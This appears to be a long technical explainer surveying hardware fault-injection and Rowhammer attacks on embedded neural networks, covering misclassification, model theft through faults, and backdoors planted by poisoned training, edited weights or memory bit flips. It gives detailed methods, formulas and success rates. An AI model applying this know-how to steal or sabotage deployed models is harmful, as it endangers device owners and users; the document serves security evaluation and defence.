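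A small computer sent pictures to the stick and signalled when each classification began. The timing varied from run to run, and the researchers could not tell when the stick reached a particular layer. They therefore fired bursts of pulses throughout the classification and scanned the whole chip, making 10 million injections in total. Most of the resulting faults were system failures, such as a crashed program or a model that would not load.

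Bhasin and colleagues then repeated injections at the settings that had caused wrong answers. Of these injections, 21% caused a misclassification, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no successful effect. The 21% is therefore the success rate for an attacker who has already finished a long search, and does not measure the success rate during the 10 million exploratory injections. With 100 repetitions, each percentage is also uncertain by several points.

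The wrong answers were of two kinds. The table shows an example of each for a picture of the digit 5.

| Case | Network's answer | Confidence in that answer | Confidence in the correct digit, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5 | 98% | 98% |
| Fault I | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Fault II | 3 | 34% | 24% |

In Fault I, a few values in the first fully connected layer (a layer in which every neuron uses all inputs) became very large, with one changing from −1.5 to 2046. The error spread through the remaining layers and gave the wrong class a very high score, which softmax turned into full confidence. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If one score exceeds another by 20, the lower-scoring class receives about two billionths of the higher-scoring class's confidence.

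Fault II changed many values in an earlier layer by a moderate amount, 1.06 on average and 6.09 at most. As a result, no class had a clearly higher final score than the others. A device that rejected answers below 50% confidence would discard the Fault II example but accept the Fault I example. Other pulses changed around 300 values in the first layer so slightly that the network still gave the right answer.

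*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* describes a larger 2026 test of the same device. Kučerák, Breier and Hou used single pulses and three full-sized classifiers that recognize 1,000 kinds of objects. After about 16,000 trials to find suitable settings, they ran 1,536 trials at the most sensitive positions. Some pulses had no effect, some reduced accuracy slightly, and others made the stick hang until the researchers cut its USB power. In 18% to 31% of the trials at sensitive positions, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until they reloaded the model.

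The collapse also occurred at similar rates when the pulse hit an idle stick with a model already loaded. Much of this damage must therefore be to stored data, as with the corrupted weights in the SRAM experiment, and an attacker doesn't need to time the pulse to a particular moment of the computation. Bhasin and colleagues did not report whether the errors in their earlier experiment persisted into the next picture, so some of those errors may also have come from lasting damage to the loaded model.

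Two shorter accounts describe attacks on object detectors, which mark where things are in a picture. According to ICM Conference's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), a talk abstract, thousands of trials on a commercial neural accelerator caused detectors to report objects that weren't there and miss real ones, at high confidence, while the device continued to run normally. The researchers used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to find the sensitive phases of the computation. *Glitching Edge AI*, a course description from the test equipment maker Keysight, lists the same effects for voltage glitches and adds that a language model can search for good glitch settings overnight. The descriptions are so similar that they may concern the same work. They show that object detectors are also vulnerable, but neither names the accelerator or gives a success rate, so the likelihood of a successful attack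 is unknown from these accounts.

### Crashes and harmless faults

Attacks meant to produce a wrong answer often crash the device instead. System errors were more common than misclassifications in the 2025 test of the Intel stick, and Gaine and colleagues encountered many freezes and restarts while searching for sensitive positions with the electromagnetic coil. A fault can corrupt an address or the order of instructions as easily as a number in the network. An abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research describes clock glitches that turned valid instructions into illegal ones, which a processor can't execute normally.

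Many other faults do not help the attacker. The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the robustness of neural networks* (Alkema, 2024) tested clock glitches on a digit classifier running on a Cortex-M4, using a single picture of a zero. Most glitches left the answer unchanged, and repeating a glitch that had changed the outputs, with the same settings, usually changed them again in only 5% to 10% of attempts. In one successful case, the score for the digit 5 rose from 3.18 to 131,075.19. The difference is 2¹⁷ to within rounding, as if the processor had added one wrong number to an otherwise correct sum.

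Alkema also tried to recreate the successful glitches by skipping instructions in a debugger, a tool for running a program step by step, but none of the attempts gave the same outputs. He had trouble establishing exactly when each glitch hit, but he also suspects that some glitches leave an instruction half finished instead of skipping it. The results for ReLU in the clothing classifier are consistent with this. The simulation of a clean skip predicted 74% accuracy, but the electromagnetic pulse reduced it to 61%, so a simulation can underestimate the damage from a real pulse.

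### Choosing the wrong answer

Researchers call an attack untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* compares 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks and classifies none as targeted, though it marks two as borderline. Most of the 17 attacks were on small networks for digits or simple pictures.

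An untargeted error can still be enough for some attackers. Someone who wants to walk past a camera undetected only needs it to output any label other than "person". The softmax attack is less flexible because it always produces the first class on the list. An attacker could use it to open a door only if the developer had listed "authorised" first.

Attackers can gain more control by disturbing argmax, the step that selects the highest score. Small devices often use argmax without softmax, because softmax doesn't change which class comes first. Argmax goes through the scores one by one and keeps the highest so far. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked this step on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. A single clock glitch made the device skip a class they chose, with a success rate of 80% to 87%, and left the results for other classes intact. They call the attack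 targeted, but they chose only which class would disappear, not which label would replace it.

In *Shuffled-ArgMax*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to full control of a classifier's output on an ordinary microcontroller. They monitored the chip's power consumption to find when the program compared the scores, then used two voltage glitches during one classification to change the answer. They could make the network misclassify handwritten digits as any of the other nine digits, and 56.92% of their attempts produced the intended one. The result is from a preprint and covers only one chip and one simple task, but the network came from a standard commercial conversion tool. It suggests that physical faults on such devices can cause errors an attacker chooses, not only random ones.

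## Can faults steal a model or trigger a hidden behaviour?

An attacker who wants to copy a model can buy the same product, open it on a workbench and inject faults for weeks. Even a thousand crashes only delay the attack, and the attacker never needs access to anyone else's device. Triggering a hidden behaviour is harder, because the attacker has to inject the fault into a device that somebody else is using, at a moment when its output matters.

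### What a thief gains from faults

Training data can be expensive to collect, so some companies keep their models secret. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) describes a thief who legally buys a few copies of a device, extracts the model and sells clones without paying for a licence.

A thief can also copy a model without faults by feeding it many inputs and recording the answers. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, cite an attack that recovered about 100,000 weights of a two-layer network almost exactly. It took around three million queries, and nobody had extended it to deeper networks. A fault gives the thief a second answer to the same input, and the difference between the two answers depends on the value the fault changed.

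Breier and colleagues derived an exact formula for the last layer of a classifier. Suppose this layer multiplies an activation x by a secret weight w and adds the product to the score of one class. A fault that flips the sign of the product lowers the score by 2wx. If softmax gives the class a confidence of p without the fault and p′ with it, then

w = ln[(1/p′ − 1) / (1/p − 1)] / (2x)

The formula works because 1/p − 1 is the ratio of the other classes' total probability to this class's, and the fault multiplies that ratio by exp(2wx). For example, if x is 1 and the confidence drops from 60% to 35.6%, the weight is 0.5.

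The thief has to know x, which requires knowing every layer before the last. That is realistic if the developer downloaded a public network and retrained only its final layer. The flower classifier would qualify only if its developer had left the rest of MobileNet unchanged. Recovering each weight also requires its own precise fault, so a ResNet-50 with ten classes would need 20,480 faults. Breier and colleagues simulated the faults in software and recovered the weights of eleven networks with errors of at most 10⁻¹³. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Mun and colleagues have since used electromagnetic pulses to extract output-layer weights from an 8-bit microcontroller.

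The simulated networks output their confidence values as 64-bit numbers. A microcontroller may report them only as whole numbers from 0 to 127, where each step is worth about 0.8 percentage points. In the example above, a weight of 0.005 would change the confidence by 0.24 points, so the thief would often see no change.

### Recovering weights bit by bit

Hector and colleagues developed a method for inferring the weight bits of fully 8-bit models using only whether a fault changes the output. A laser forces one bit of a weight to 1, the same kind of fault that Dumont and colleagues used to damage a digit classifier. If the output changes, the bit must have been 0. If it doesn't, the bit may have been 1 already, or it may have been 0 and the change was too small to affect the output. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack and have used it to recover secret keys.

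The choice of input strongly affects how many bits an attacker can recover. When a network is fully confident in its answer, a small change in one weight rarely shows in the output. On a digit classifier, inputs that left the network uncertain revealed 64 times as many bits, on average, as inputs it classified confidently. Hector and colleagues therefore generated artificial inputs that made the network uncertain, which they could do without real pictures or knowledge of the weights.

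A second rule fills in many of the missing bits. If forcing a low bit from 0 to 1 changed the output, doing the same to a higher bit should have changed it too, because higher bits change the weight by more. A higher bit that had no effect was therefore probably 1 already. For a weight of 125, or 01111101 in binary, the faults might reveal only the two zeros. The rule then supplies the five ones between them, leaving only the last bit unknown. In a simulated attack on a small convolutional network, the rule raised the share of recovered bits from 47% to 80%.

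With 1,500 inputs, the simulation recovered about 90% of the top bits. Filling in the unknown bits at random gave a model with only 26% accuracy. Hector and colleagues used the recovered bits to restrict the training of a copy, for which they had 8% of the original training pictures. The original model classified 79.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

| Top bits recovered (%, at least) | Accuracy of the copy (%) | Pictures on which copy and original agree (%) |
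|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75.27 | 85.58 |
| 80 | 69.36 | 77.00 |
| 70 | 54.59 | 61.10 |
| 60 | 40.55 | 44.66 |

Hector and colleagues give no result for a copy trained on the same pictures without any stolen bits, so it is hard to tell how much of the 75% is due to the faults. But the copy was clearly useful for attacking the original. They made small changes to pictures to fool the copy, and the same altered pictures reduced the original's accuracy to 1.83%. A thief who has faulted one device on a workbench could then attack other devices with the same model through their inputs alone.

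Hector and colleagues also tested the method with a real laser, but on a much smaller network, the 620-weight digit classifier from Dumont's experiment. They recovered 90% of the top bits with 15 inputs. Each bit needed one faulted classification per input, about 74,000 in total, and the test took three hours. The chip was open, a trigger signal marked the right moment, and the researchers had full access to the program.

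The time needed grows quickly with the size of the model. The simulated network has 715,520 bits, so testing each of them with 1,500 inputs would require over a billion faulted classifications. The laser test took 150 milliseconds per classification, so this would take about five years. Using 150 inputs, which were enough for 80% of the top bits, would cut this to about six months. A thief could shorten the attack considerably by optimising the program, skipping bits they already know and ignoring the lowest ones, but they would still have to keep an opened chip aligned under a laser for a long time.

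The thief must also know the network's structure, see its confidence values and own a second device for studying the memory layout. CEA's *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* presents the research as a step towards evaluation methods for embedded models. These conditions are easy to meet in an evaluation.

### Stealing a decision tree

Some models on microcontrollers are decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree is a series of tests, each comparing one feature of the input with a threshold, such as "is the temperature below 20?" Each result determines the next test, until the program reaches a leaf, which holds the answer.

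An attacker can find many of a decision tree's thresholds without faults by changing one feature until the answer changes. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) adds faults that force a chosen test to branch in one direction regardless of the input. The resulting answer helps the attacker identify which feature that test uses, and can also expose repeated tests of the same feature. If the path to a leaf requires a temperature below 9, then below 6, then below 3, changing the input from that leaf reveals only the limit of 3, and the faults uncover the other two.

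The table compares simulated attacks on five trees with an older method that uses only queries. The *BarkBeetle* totals include the runs with faults.

| Tree | Leaves | Queries without faults | *BarkBeetle* queries | Runs with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 9 | 169 | 164 | 45 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 11 | 256 | 248 | 29 |
| Medical charges | 50 | 2,541 | 1,718 | 311 |
| Bitcoin price | 147 | 11,460 | 4,092 | 831 |
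| Appliance energy use | 158 | 10,342 | 5,355 | 329 |

Both methods produced trees as accurate as the originals. Using faults saved many queries on the larger trees but only five and eight on the two small ones, where the main benefit was the extra detail about repeated tests.

These totals assume that every fault works on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues tried real voltage glitches on a Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontroller running the diabetes tree. They report 703 extra runs for the 29 faults in their results section, but about 1,900 in the introduction. Even the lower figure brings the total to 951, nearly four times as many as the method without faults, so on this tree the faults save no queries. The extra runs hardly slow the thief down, because they took only about half a millisecond of processor time.

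The thief doesn't need to know anything about the tree beforehand, but must know when each test runs. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief can learn this from the chip's timing or power consumption. They also switched off the chip's built-in glitch detection. The thief must also be able to tell the leaves apart, which is easy if each outputs a different number and harder if the only outputs are yes and no. The method doesn't directly apply to popular models such as XGBoost, which combine the outputs of many trees into one answer.

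An attacker who can defeat the chip's debug lock and read out the firmware gets the model, whether it is a tree or a network, without any of this reconstruction.

### A backdoor that waits for a fault

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. As *The Weight of a Bit* explains, the attacker normally puts the trigger in the input. The trigger might be a small sticker in front of a camera. In July 2026, Hommes and colleagues described LATCH, an attack in which the trigger is a physical fault.

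The attacker uses a copy of the target board to find a fault that repeatedly changes one byte in the same way. They then tamper with a model so that this change makes it output the class they want. The owner installs the model, which works normally until the attacker comes near the device and injects the fault. Hommes and colleagues fitted the model to a fault their equipment could already produce. This makes their attack less demanding than Rakin's, which starts from the model, searches for damaging bits and requires faults in exactly those bits.

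They tampered with models in two ways. First, they poisoned the training. For 10% of the training pictures, they set one activation inside the network to 127, the highest value of a signed 8-bit integer, and changed the label to the target class, so the network learned to associate that activation value with that class. The second method needs no training data. They edited the weights of an already trained digit classifier so that a 127 in the right place would pass through the remaining layers and raise the target class's score. The edited classifier scored 97.4% on normal pictures, compared with 99.4% for the poisoned one, and an owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the difference.

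### How often the trigger works

Hommes and colleagues tested LATCH on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers with small 8-bit networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table shows the fault success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced the intended change.

| Pictures | Where the fault lands | Electromagnetic pulse (%) | Voltage glitch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One pixel of the input | 34.3 | 32.2 |
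| Digits | First convolution layer | 20.2 | 99.9 |
| Digits | Second convolution layer | 17.8 | 100.0 |
| Digits | Second layer, one chosen instruction | 13.0 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Second convolution layer | 5.8 | 100.0 |

In every test where the fault was injected successfully, the model output the attacker's class, so almost all the uncertainty is in the physical injection. At a success rate of 5.8% per attempt, an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average. For the chosen instruction, the first success came after a median of six attempts, and 76% of first successes came within ten.

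Each attempt uses up one classification, so how much these rates matter depends on the device. If a single wrong answer opens a door, the attacker can keep trying until it does. If the device acts only when three pictures in a row give the same answer, an attacker with a 13% success rate has about a 1 in 450 chance of succeeding on any given three. Voltage glitches almost eliminate this problem because they succeed nearly every time, but they require a connection to the chip's power supply, and Hommes and colleagues obtained the near-perfect rates on a board made for glitching experiments. The electromagnetic tests used an ordinary evaluation board without hardware changes.

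In both cases, the researchers had added trigger signals to the program to mark the operation they wanted to hit. They say that finding the right moment is harder without these signals, and leave timing from the chip's own emissions to future work. Fukuda, Lee and Wu timed their glitches from power consumption, so this obstacle can probably be overcome. Software changes may be a bigger obstacle, because the attack depends on how a particular program handles a particular byte. If the owner compiles the model with a different library, the attacker may have to study the fault again, and by then it may be too late to adjust the backdoor.

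Hommes and colleagues injected the same single fault into untampered networks and found no loss of accuracy. An attacker who has physical access but has not tampered with the model therefore gains nothing from this method, and would need the more disruptive faults that Gaine, Lee and others used.

### What four detectors found

Hommes and colleagues checked their models with four well-known backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that would push every picture into the same class. STRIP overlays incoming pictures with others and flags them if the prediction hardly varies. Activation Clustering looks for poisoned examples that form a separate group inside the network, and ABS tests whether stimulating a single neuron forces a class.

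| Detector | Digits, pixel | Digits, first layer | Digits, second layer | CIFAR-10, pixel | CIFAR-10, first layer | CIFAR-10, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| STRIP | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Activation Clustering | Found | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| ABS | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

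The deeper the trigger, the fewer detectors found it, and none found the one in the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Most of these detectors look for a trigger in the picture, which LATCH never changes, and this helps explain why they missed it. Hommes and colleagues also let STRIP use the fault in its checks. It then caught the backdoor almost every time but rejected nearly all the harmless pictures too, so it was useless in practice.

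Despite these results, other kinds of inspection could find the backdoor. Judging by their accuracies, all six models in the comparison came from poisoned training, so the detectors were apparently never run on the version with edited weights. That version has 16 filters in which every weight but one is zero and the remaining one is at its maximum, a pattern that anyone inspecting the weights would notice. An owner with a trusted copy of the original could find the edits even more easily by comparing the two files. Poisoned training is harder to uncover this way because there may be no clean original.

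### What the fault adds for someone who can already tamper

Hommes and colleagues suggest that LATCH could make a car read a stop sign as any speed limit the attacker chooses. The attacker would have to choose the speed limit when tampering with the model, then get a coil or a wire to the right chip in the car and inject the fault as the sign came into view. An attacker who can alter the model could instead give it an ordinary backdoor triggered by a sticker on the sign, which would be much simpler. A sticker costs almost nothing, works at a distance and requires no knowledge of the chip.

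The fault has some advantages as a trigger. It got past detectors that caught the pixel trigger, and a test with ordinary pictures is unlikely to set off the hidden behaviour. It also works when the attacker cannot influence the input, as with a vibration sensor sealed inside a machine. But the attacker has to be present at the device, may need many attempts and has to know early which chip and software the owner will use.

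An attacker who controls the whole firmware has little use for a fault, because they can hide a simpler trigger in the program code. LATCH makes more sense for someone who supplies only the model, expects the buyer to check it for backdoors and can later get to the device.

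## How close must the attacker be, and can it be done remotely?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers had the device in front of them. The table orders the methods by the access they require. The times are estimates based on the preparation each method involves, because the papers report success rates rather than time on site. The times for the physical methods are for an attacker who has already practised on a copy of the device.

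| Access the attacker needs | Method | Likely time at the device | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of the device, with the chip's package opened | Laser | Hours or days, usually in a laboratory | An opened and possibly damaged chip |
| Possession of the device, with access to the circuit board | Voltage or clock glitch | Minutes to hours | An opened case, wires or solder marks |
| A coil within about a centimetre of the chip | Electromagnetic pulse | Minutes | Often none on the chip; perhaps an opened case and some crashes |
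| A replacement part that someone else fits | Electromagnetic pulse from inside the part | None | The part itself |
| Code running on the device | Rowhammer, or misuse of voltage and frequency controls | None | No physical marks; perhaps an unfamiliar program or log entries |
| A transmitter further away | Radiated interference | As long as the transmission lasts | Odd sensor readings or restarts |

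The first two rows suit an attacker who owns the device or can take it away. The laser must be present for every new fault, so a camera returned to its pole would be safe from it. Voltage glitches need less preparation than a laser. Liu and colleagues list a smart meter, a Starlink satellite terminal and the Nintendo Switch games console among their real-life targets, and an attacker can have any of these at home.

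Electromagnetic pulses need even less preparation and take little time. If a classification lasts 30 milliseconds, the attacker could disturb ten in under a second, provided that the pulse generator recharges fast enough and the device doesn't crash. The attacker would therefore spend most of the visit reaching the chip and placing the coil.

### Why the coil has to be so close

The coil in *The Weight of a Bit* had a tip 4 mm wide and was 1 mm above the memory chip. The magnetic field on the axis of a simple round coil is

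B = μ₀ × I × R² / (2 × (R² + z²)^(3/2))

Here I is the current multiplied by the number of turns, R is the coil's radius, z is the distance from the coil and μ₀ is a physical constant. Once z is much larger than R, the field falls with the cube of the distance. For a coil with a radius of 2 mm and a fixed current, the formula gives these values:

| Distance from the coil | Field compared with 1 mm |
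|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 |
| 1.1 cm | 1/125 |
| 10 cm | 1/90,000 |
| 1 m | 1/90,000,000 |

A real probe has a magnetic core, which changes the exact numbers but not the steep decline. The core also concentrates the field under the tip and reduces interference elsewhere, which helps in hitting one part of a chip but makes the probe even less suitable for working at a distance. In the memory experiment, the damage dropped sharply in the second half of the chip's addresses. *The Weight of a Bit* suggests that those cells may have been beyond the probe's effective reach, although the chip is only 12 by 20 mm. The way the memory handles data could also explain the drop.

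A larger coil reaches further but is less precise. A coil fifty times larger, with a diameter of 20 cm, could produce the same field 5 cm away with fifty times the current. It would expose the whole device to that field, including the power supply, the sensors and every other chip on the board.

### What a distant transmitter can disturb

The strength of a radio wave is inversely proportional to distance, while the field around a coil weakens with the cube of distance. At 300 MHz, where the wavelength is 1 m, the wave is stronger than the transmitter's near field beyond about 16 cm. An attacker with a powerful transmitter and a directional antenna could therefore disturb electronics from much further away than one with a coil.

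The attacker cannot aim such a wave at one part of a chip. An antenna at a distance cannot focus a wave to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength, which is 50 cm in this example. The whole device receives about the same field, and the parts that pick up the most energy are the ones affected first. Faraday's law, which *The Weight of a Bit* uses to explain electromagnetic fault injection, shows which parts these are:

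V = −dΦ/dt

V is the voltage induced in a loop of wire, and Φ is the magnetic flux through the loop. If the field is uniform, the flux is the field multiplied by the loop's area. A sensor cable and its return wire might form a loop 10 cm long and 1 cm wide, with an area of 1,000 mm². In the same field, a 1 mm² loop inside the chip would pick up only a thousandth of the voltage.

The cable also often carries a weaker signal. Many sensors produce only a few millivolts, and the amplifier that boosts their signal also boosts any interference. Digital signals inside the chip have a much wider margin between 0 and 1. A distant transmitter is therefore more likely to cause a false temperature or vibration reading than to change a chosen weight. The model would then compute correctly from a wrong input, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a wrong answer. Protecting the weights or checking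 the computation would not prevent this.

More power strengthens the interference throughout the device, so data links may fail or the processor may restart before the attacker causes a useful error in the model. Timing is also difficult from a distance. Researchers have timed glitches without a trigger signal by measuring the chip's power consumption, which normally requires a connection to the board.

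None of the experiments on models described above used a distant transmitter, so these limits come from physics rather than from failed attempts. There is no single safe distance, because the range depends on the transmitter's power and frequency, the length of the cables and the shielding. A range measured on one sensor may not hold for another.

### A replacement part that contains the coil

An attacker can also get a coil close to the chip by having someone else install it. *Practical, Low-Cost Fault Injection Attacks on Personal Smart Devices* (Delarea and Oren, 2022) proposes hiding a small pulse generator in a replacement part, such as a phone screen, a router's interface card or the battery of a health sensor. Repair technicians often fit such parts without checking where they came from. The part would sit inside the case, and often inside the electromagnetic shielding, in a fixed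 position relative to the processor, and would draw power from the device.

Delarea and Oren tested the pulse generator but didn't build it into a part. They mounted a simple coil 1.1 cm above the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer. A program with administrator rights on the device signed messages with a secret key. Their own code had only ordinary user rights, but it could request signatures repeatedly. One faulty RSA signature can reveal the key, so they needed only one useful error.

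In a first scan, all 19 attempts at the best coil position produced a faulty signature. In a longer test at that position, 135 of 400 pulses (34%) produced a faulty signature, 258 crashed the device, and seven had no effect. The longer test is the better guide to reliability, and 34% is still more than enough to steal a key.

They also tried the generator on the ATmega328P, the small microcontroller for which *Deep Microcompression* shrank a neural network. The chip ran a program that only counted in a loop, and 8 of 10 pulses caused a wrong count. Neural networks on such chips also rely on loop counters, and Gaine and colleagues showed that ending a loop early can cause a misclassification. Ten pulses on a counting program are weak evidence for a success rate, but the experiment shows that a simple generator can disturb this class of chip.

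An attack on a model would be harder than the attack on the signing key, because the part would have to cause a wrong answer when the answer mattered, not just once in several hundred attempts. Delarea and Oren suggest a hidden communication channel between the part and a program on the device, which would let an attacker start the attack remotely but would also require getting code onto the device. If nearly two in three pulses caused a crash, as on the Raspberry Pi, the owner would probably notice and might suspect the new part.

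Delarea and Oren describe the remaining steps as engineering work. The generator must be made smaller, and the attacker must adapt each part to a specific product. That effort makes more sense against a common model of camera or phone than against a single unusual sensor. The attacker also needs some influence over repairs or supplies, but then never has to visit the device.

### How software can flip bits in memory

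Rowhammer causes faults without a coil by exploiting a weakness of DRAM, the memory that most computers and phones use for running programs. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row of cells slightly speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows. If a program reads the same rows often enough before the next refresh, some bits in the neighbouring rows change.

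The attack can work only if

N × t_row ≤ t_refresh

N is the number of times the attacker must open a row to cause a flip, t_row is the shortest time between two openings and t_refresh is the time between refreshes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, give a typical t_row of about 45 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and cite laboratory measurements of N for several kinds of memory. Multiplying the two gives the shortest possible time to a flip:

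| Memory | Openings needed for a flip | Shortest time, at 45 ns each |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, in older computers | 139,000 | 6.3 ms |
| HBM2, in server accelerators | about 20,000 | 0.9 ms |
| DDR4, in newer computers | 10,000 | 0.45 ms |
| LPDDR4, in phones and small computers | 4,800 | 0.22 ms |

All of these times are far below 64 milliseconds. Newer memory needs fewer openings because its cells are smaller and closer together. The low-power memory common in small devices needs the fewest of any type in the table.

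Memory makers responded with a protection called target row refresh, which detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Researchers have repeatedly evaded it with irregular access patterns, but not every machine is easy to attack. Between December 2024 and June 2025, volunteers ran an automated Rowhammer test on a wide range of computers, and only 126 of the 1,006 results (12.5%) showed flipped bits. More than half of the runs failed earlier, at the step that works out how the processor arranges its memory. The share of machines with vulnerable memory may therefore be higher, but an attacker using an automated tool would face the same failures.

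In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker's code usually needs only the rights of an ordinary user. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that worked from JavaScript, the language of web pages, and over a network. An attacker can therefore use Rowhammer entirely remotely if the device runs the attacker's code or accepts suitable network traffic.

Rowhammer also requires preparation on the actual target. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that bits can flip in very different places on two memory chips of the same type from the same manufacturer. An attacker with a coil can learn a lot from a copy of the device, but an attacker using Rowhammer has to map the weak cells in the victim's own memory. That takes repeated access to the machine, though not physical access.

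### Why most microcontrollers are outside its reach

The flower classifier's microcontroller has no DRAM. Its SRAM holds each bit in a circuit of transistors that maintains the value as long as it has power. This circuit has no leaking charge to restore, so repeated reads do not cause the Rowhammer effect. The weights are in flash, which uses a different kind of cell and keeps its contents without refreshing.

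The software on a microcontroller is another obstacle to Rowhammer, which is most useful when an attacker can run a program alongside the victim's but cannot alter the victim's data directly. Many microcontrollers run a single program from one supplier, with no web browser and no other users. An attacker who could add code to that program would usually control the model already.

Some developers, however, add an external memory chip to a microcontroller when a model needs more working space. If that chip is DRAM, Rowhammer becomes physically possible, although the attacker still needs a way to run suitable code.

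Larger edge computers are more exposed because they often use DRAM and run Linux, and some host programs from several suppliers. Researchers have caused Rowhammer flips on a Raspberry Pi by running code on its graphics processor, despite the protection in its LPDDR4 memory. An owner assessing a device should therefore check what kind of memory holds the weights and who else can run code on the device.

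### Graphics memory

Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits with Rowhammer in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested. They then placed the 16-bit floating-point weights of image classifiers at the vulnerable positions.

Two of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of a weight. Either one was enough to leave five well-known networks with almost no correct answers when classifying photographs into 1,000 classes. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% in one test. Two other flips landed in the fraction part and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker may need several attempts to hit a damaging weight, but eight were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The same attack on 32-bit models found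 no flip in the right position.

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker and the victim run programs on the same graphics card and that error correction is off. These conditions fit a shared server better than a small device. They found no bit flips on an A100, a server card with HBM2e memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop card. This may be due to stronger memory, better protection or the limits of the access patterns they tried.

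Error correction now appears to offer less protection than it did in 2025. The usual scheme can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two. *GPUThor* (2026) describes irregular memory access patterns that caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with error correction off. The attack also produced 387 double flips and two triple flips that error correction could not repair. A double flip can crash a program or the whole card, because the memory detects an error it cannot fix. A triple flip is rarer but potentially more useful to an attacker, because the correction may treat it as a single error and change the wrong bit. *GPUThor* used such faults to cause denial of service and gain higher privileges on cards with error correction on.

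All four cards are far larger than the devices where most small models run. They matter for an edge server that processes video from many cameras, particularly if several customers share it. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, told its members to prioritize multi-user machines, GDDR6 cards and systems where users can run any code. An attacker does not start with the ability to run code on a card that runs only its owner's software.

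### Backdoors installed through memory

Several recent Rowhammer attacks install a backdoor that responds to a pattern in the picture, instead of ruining the model. In LATCH, the attacker tampered with the model beforehand and needed a fault at the device each time. In these Rowhammer attacks, the fault changes the model after the owner has installed it, and the backdoor then works for every later picture with the pattern until the device reloads the weights. The attacker never has to be near the chip, although somebody has to put the pattern in front of the camera.

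Researchers have reduced the number of flips this requires. For ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues report 84 flips for one early method and 12 for a later one. OneFlip, a method published in 2025, needs only one flip in a 32-bit floating-point model. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) write in *BridgeHammer* that one flip is enough for some models but not all.

An attack that needs fewer flips is not necessarily easier on real memory. Roy and colleagues cite a figure of 0.05% for the share of memory cells that Rowhammer can flip. At that rate, a 4 KB page of memory (32,768 bits) would contain about 16 vulnerable cells on average, and only about one page in 2,000 would have one at the position of the particular weight bit the attacker wants to flip. The attacker can search a large memory for such a page and get the system to place the weights there, but the page will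 also have about 15 other vulnerable cells. Some of these will flip as well, and in a floating-point model a single unwanted flip in an exponent can ruin the network.

Roy and colleagues' own method, ROBBIN, starts from the memory instead. It first records which bits flip in a particular chip, then tries different placements of the weights and keeps those where all the flips together produce a good backdoor. They tested it on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, in 32-bit floats and 8-bit integers, with three ordinary DDR4 chips. The networks gave the attacker's label to close to 90% of the pictures with the trigger pattern, and accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%. Roy and colleagues rate OneFlip as unreliable under heavy hammering. They developed a competing method, but the arithmetic above supports the general concern.

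Roy and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary user who shares a cloud or edge computer with the victim, knows the model and has time to map the memory. The attack changes the weights in memory but not on disk, so checking the file alone would reveal nothing, but comparing the two copies would show the changes. The attacker's program also has to run on the machine and use the memory heavily, so Roy and colleagues go too far when they say such attacks leave no forensic traces.

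BridgeHammer extends the method to computers where the main processor and the graphics processor share the same DRAM, as in many compact computers. A separate graphics card holds the weights in its own memory, which a program that hammers the main memory can't corrupt. When the memory is shared, a program on the main processor can corrupt the weights that the graphics processor then uses. Wang, Roy and Fei tested three networks in two number formats on an Intel Core i7-8700, a desktop processor with built-in graphics, and 8 GB of DDR4. On average, 88.9% of pictures with the trigger got the attacker's label, while accuracy on normal pictures was 86.3%.

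This attack requires the attacker's program to share memory with the victim's program, track its progress, and pause it twice, once to move the weights and once to flip the bits. Linux normally allows a program to pause another only if both run under the same user account or the first has special rights. An attacker with that access may have simpler ways to change the model, so the result is better evidence of what the hardware allows than of what an outsider could do.

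### Misuse of voltage and frequency controls

Some fault attacks work entirely in software. Liu and colleagues call Rowhammer the only one, but Delarea and Oren cite several others, which use the power management of phones and computers. The processors in these devices change their clock frequency and supply voltage while running, to save energy or work faster. Software selects the settings, and on some processors it could select combinations outside the safe range.

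Too high a frequency or too low a voltage causes the same errors as a clock or voltage glitch. The attacker needs no wires because the device's own power and clock circuits cause the disturbance.

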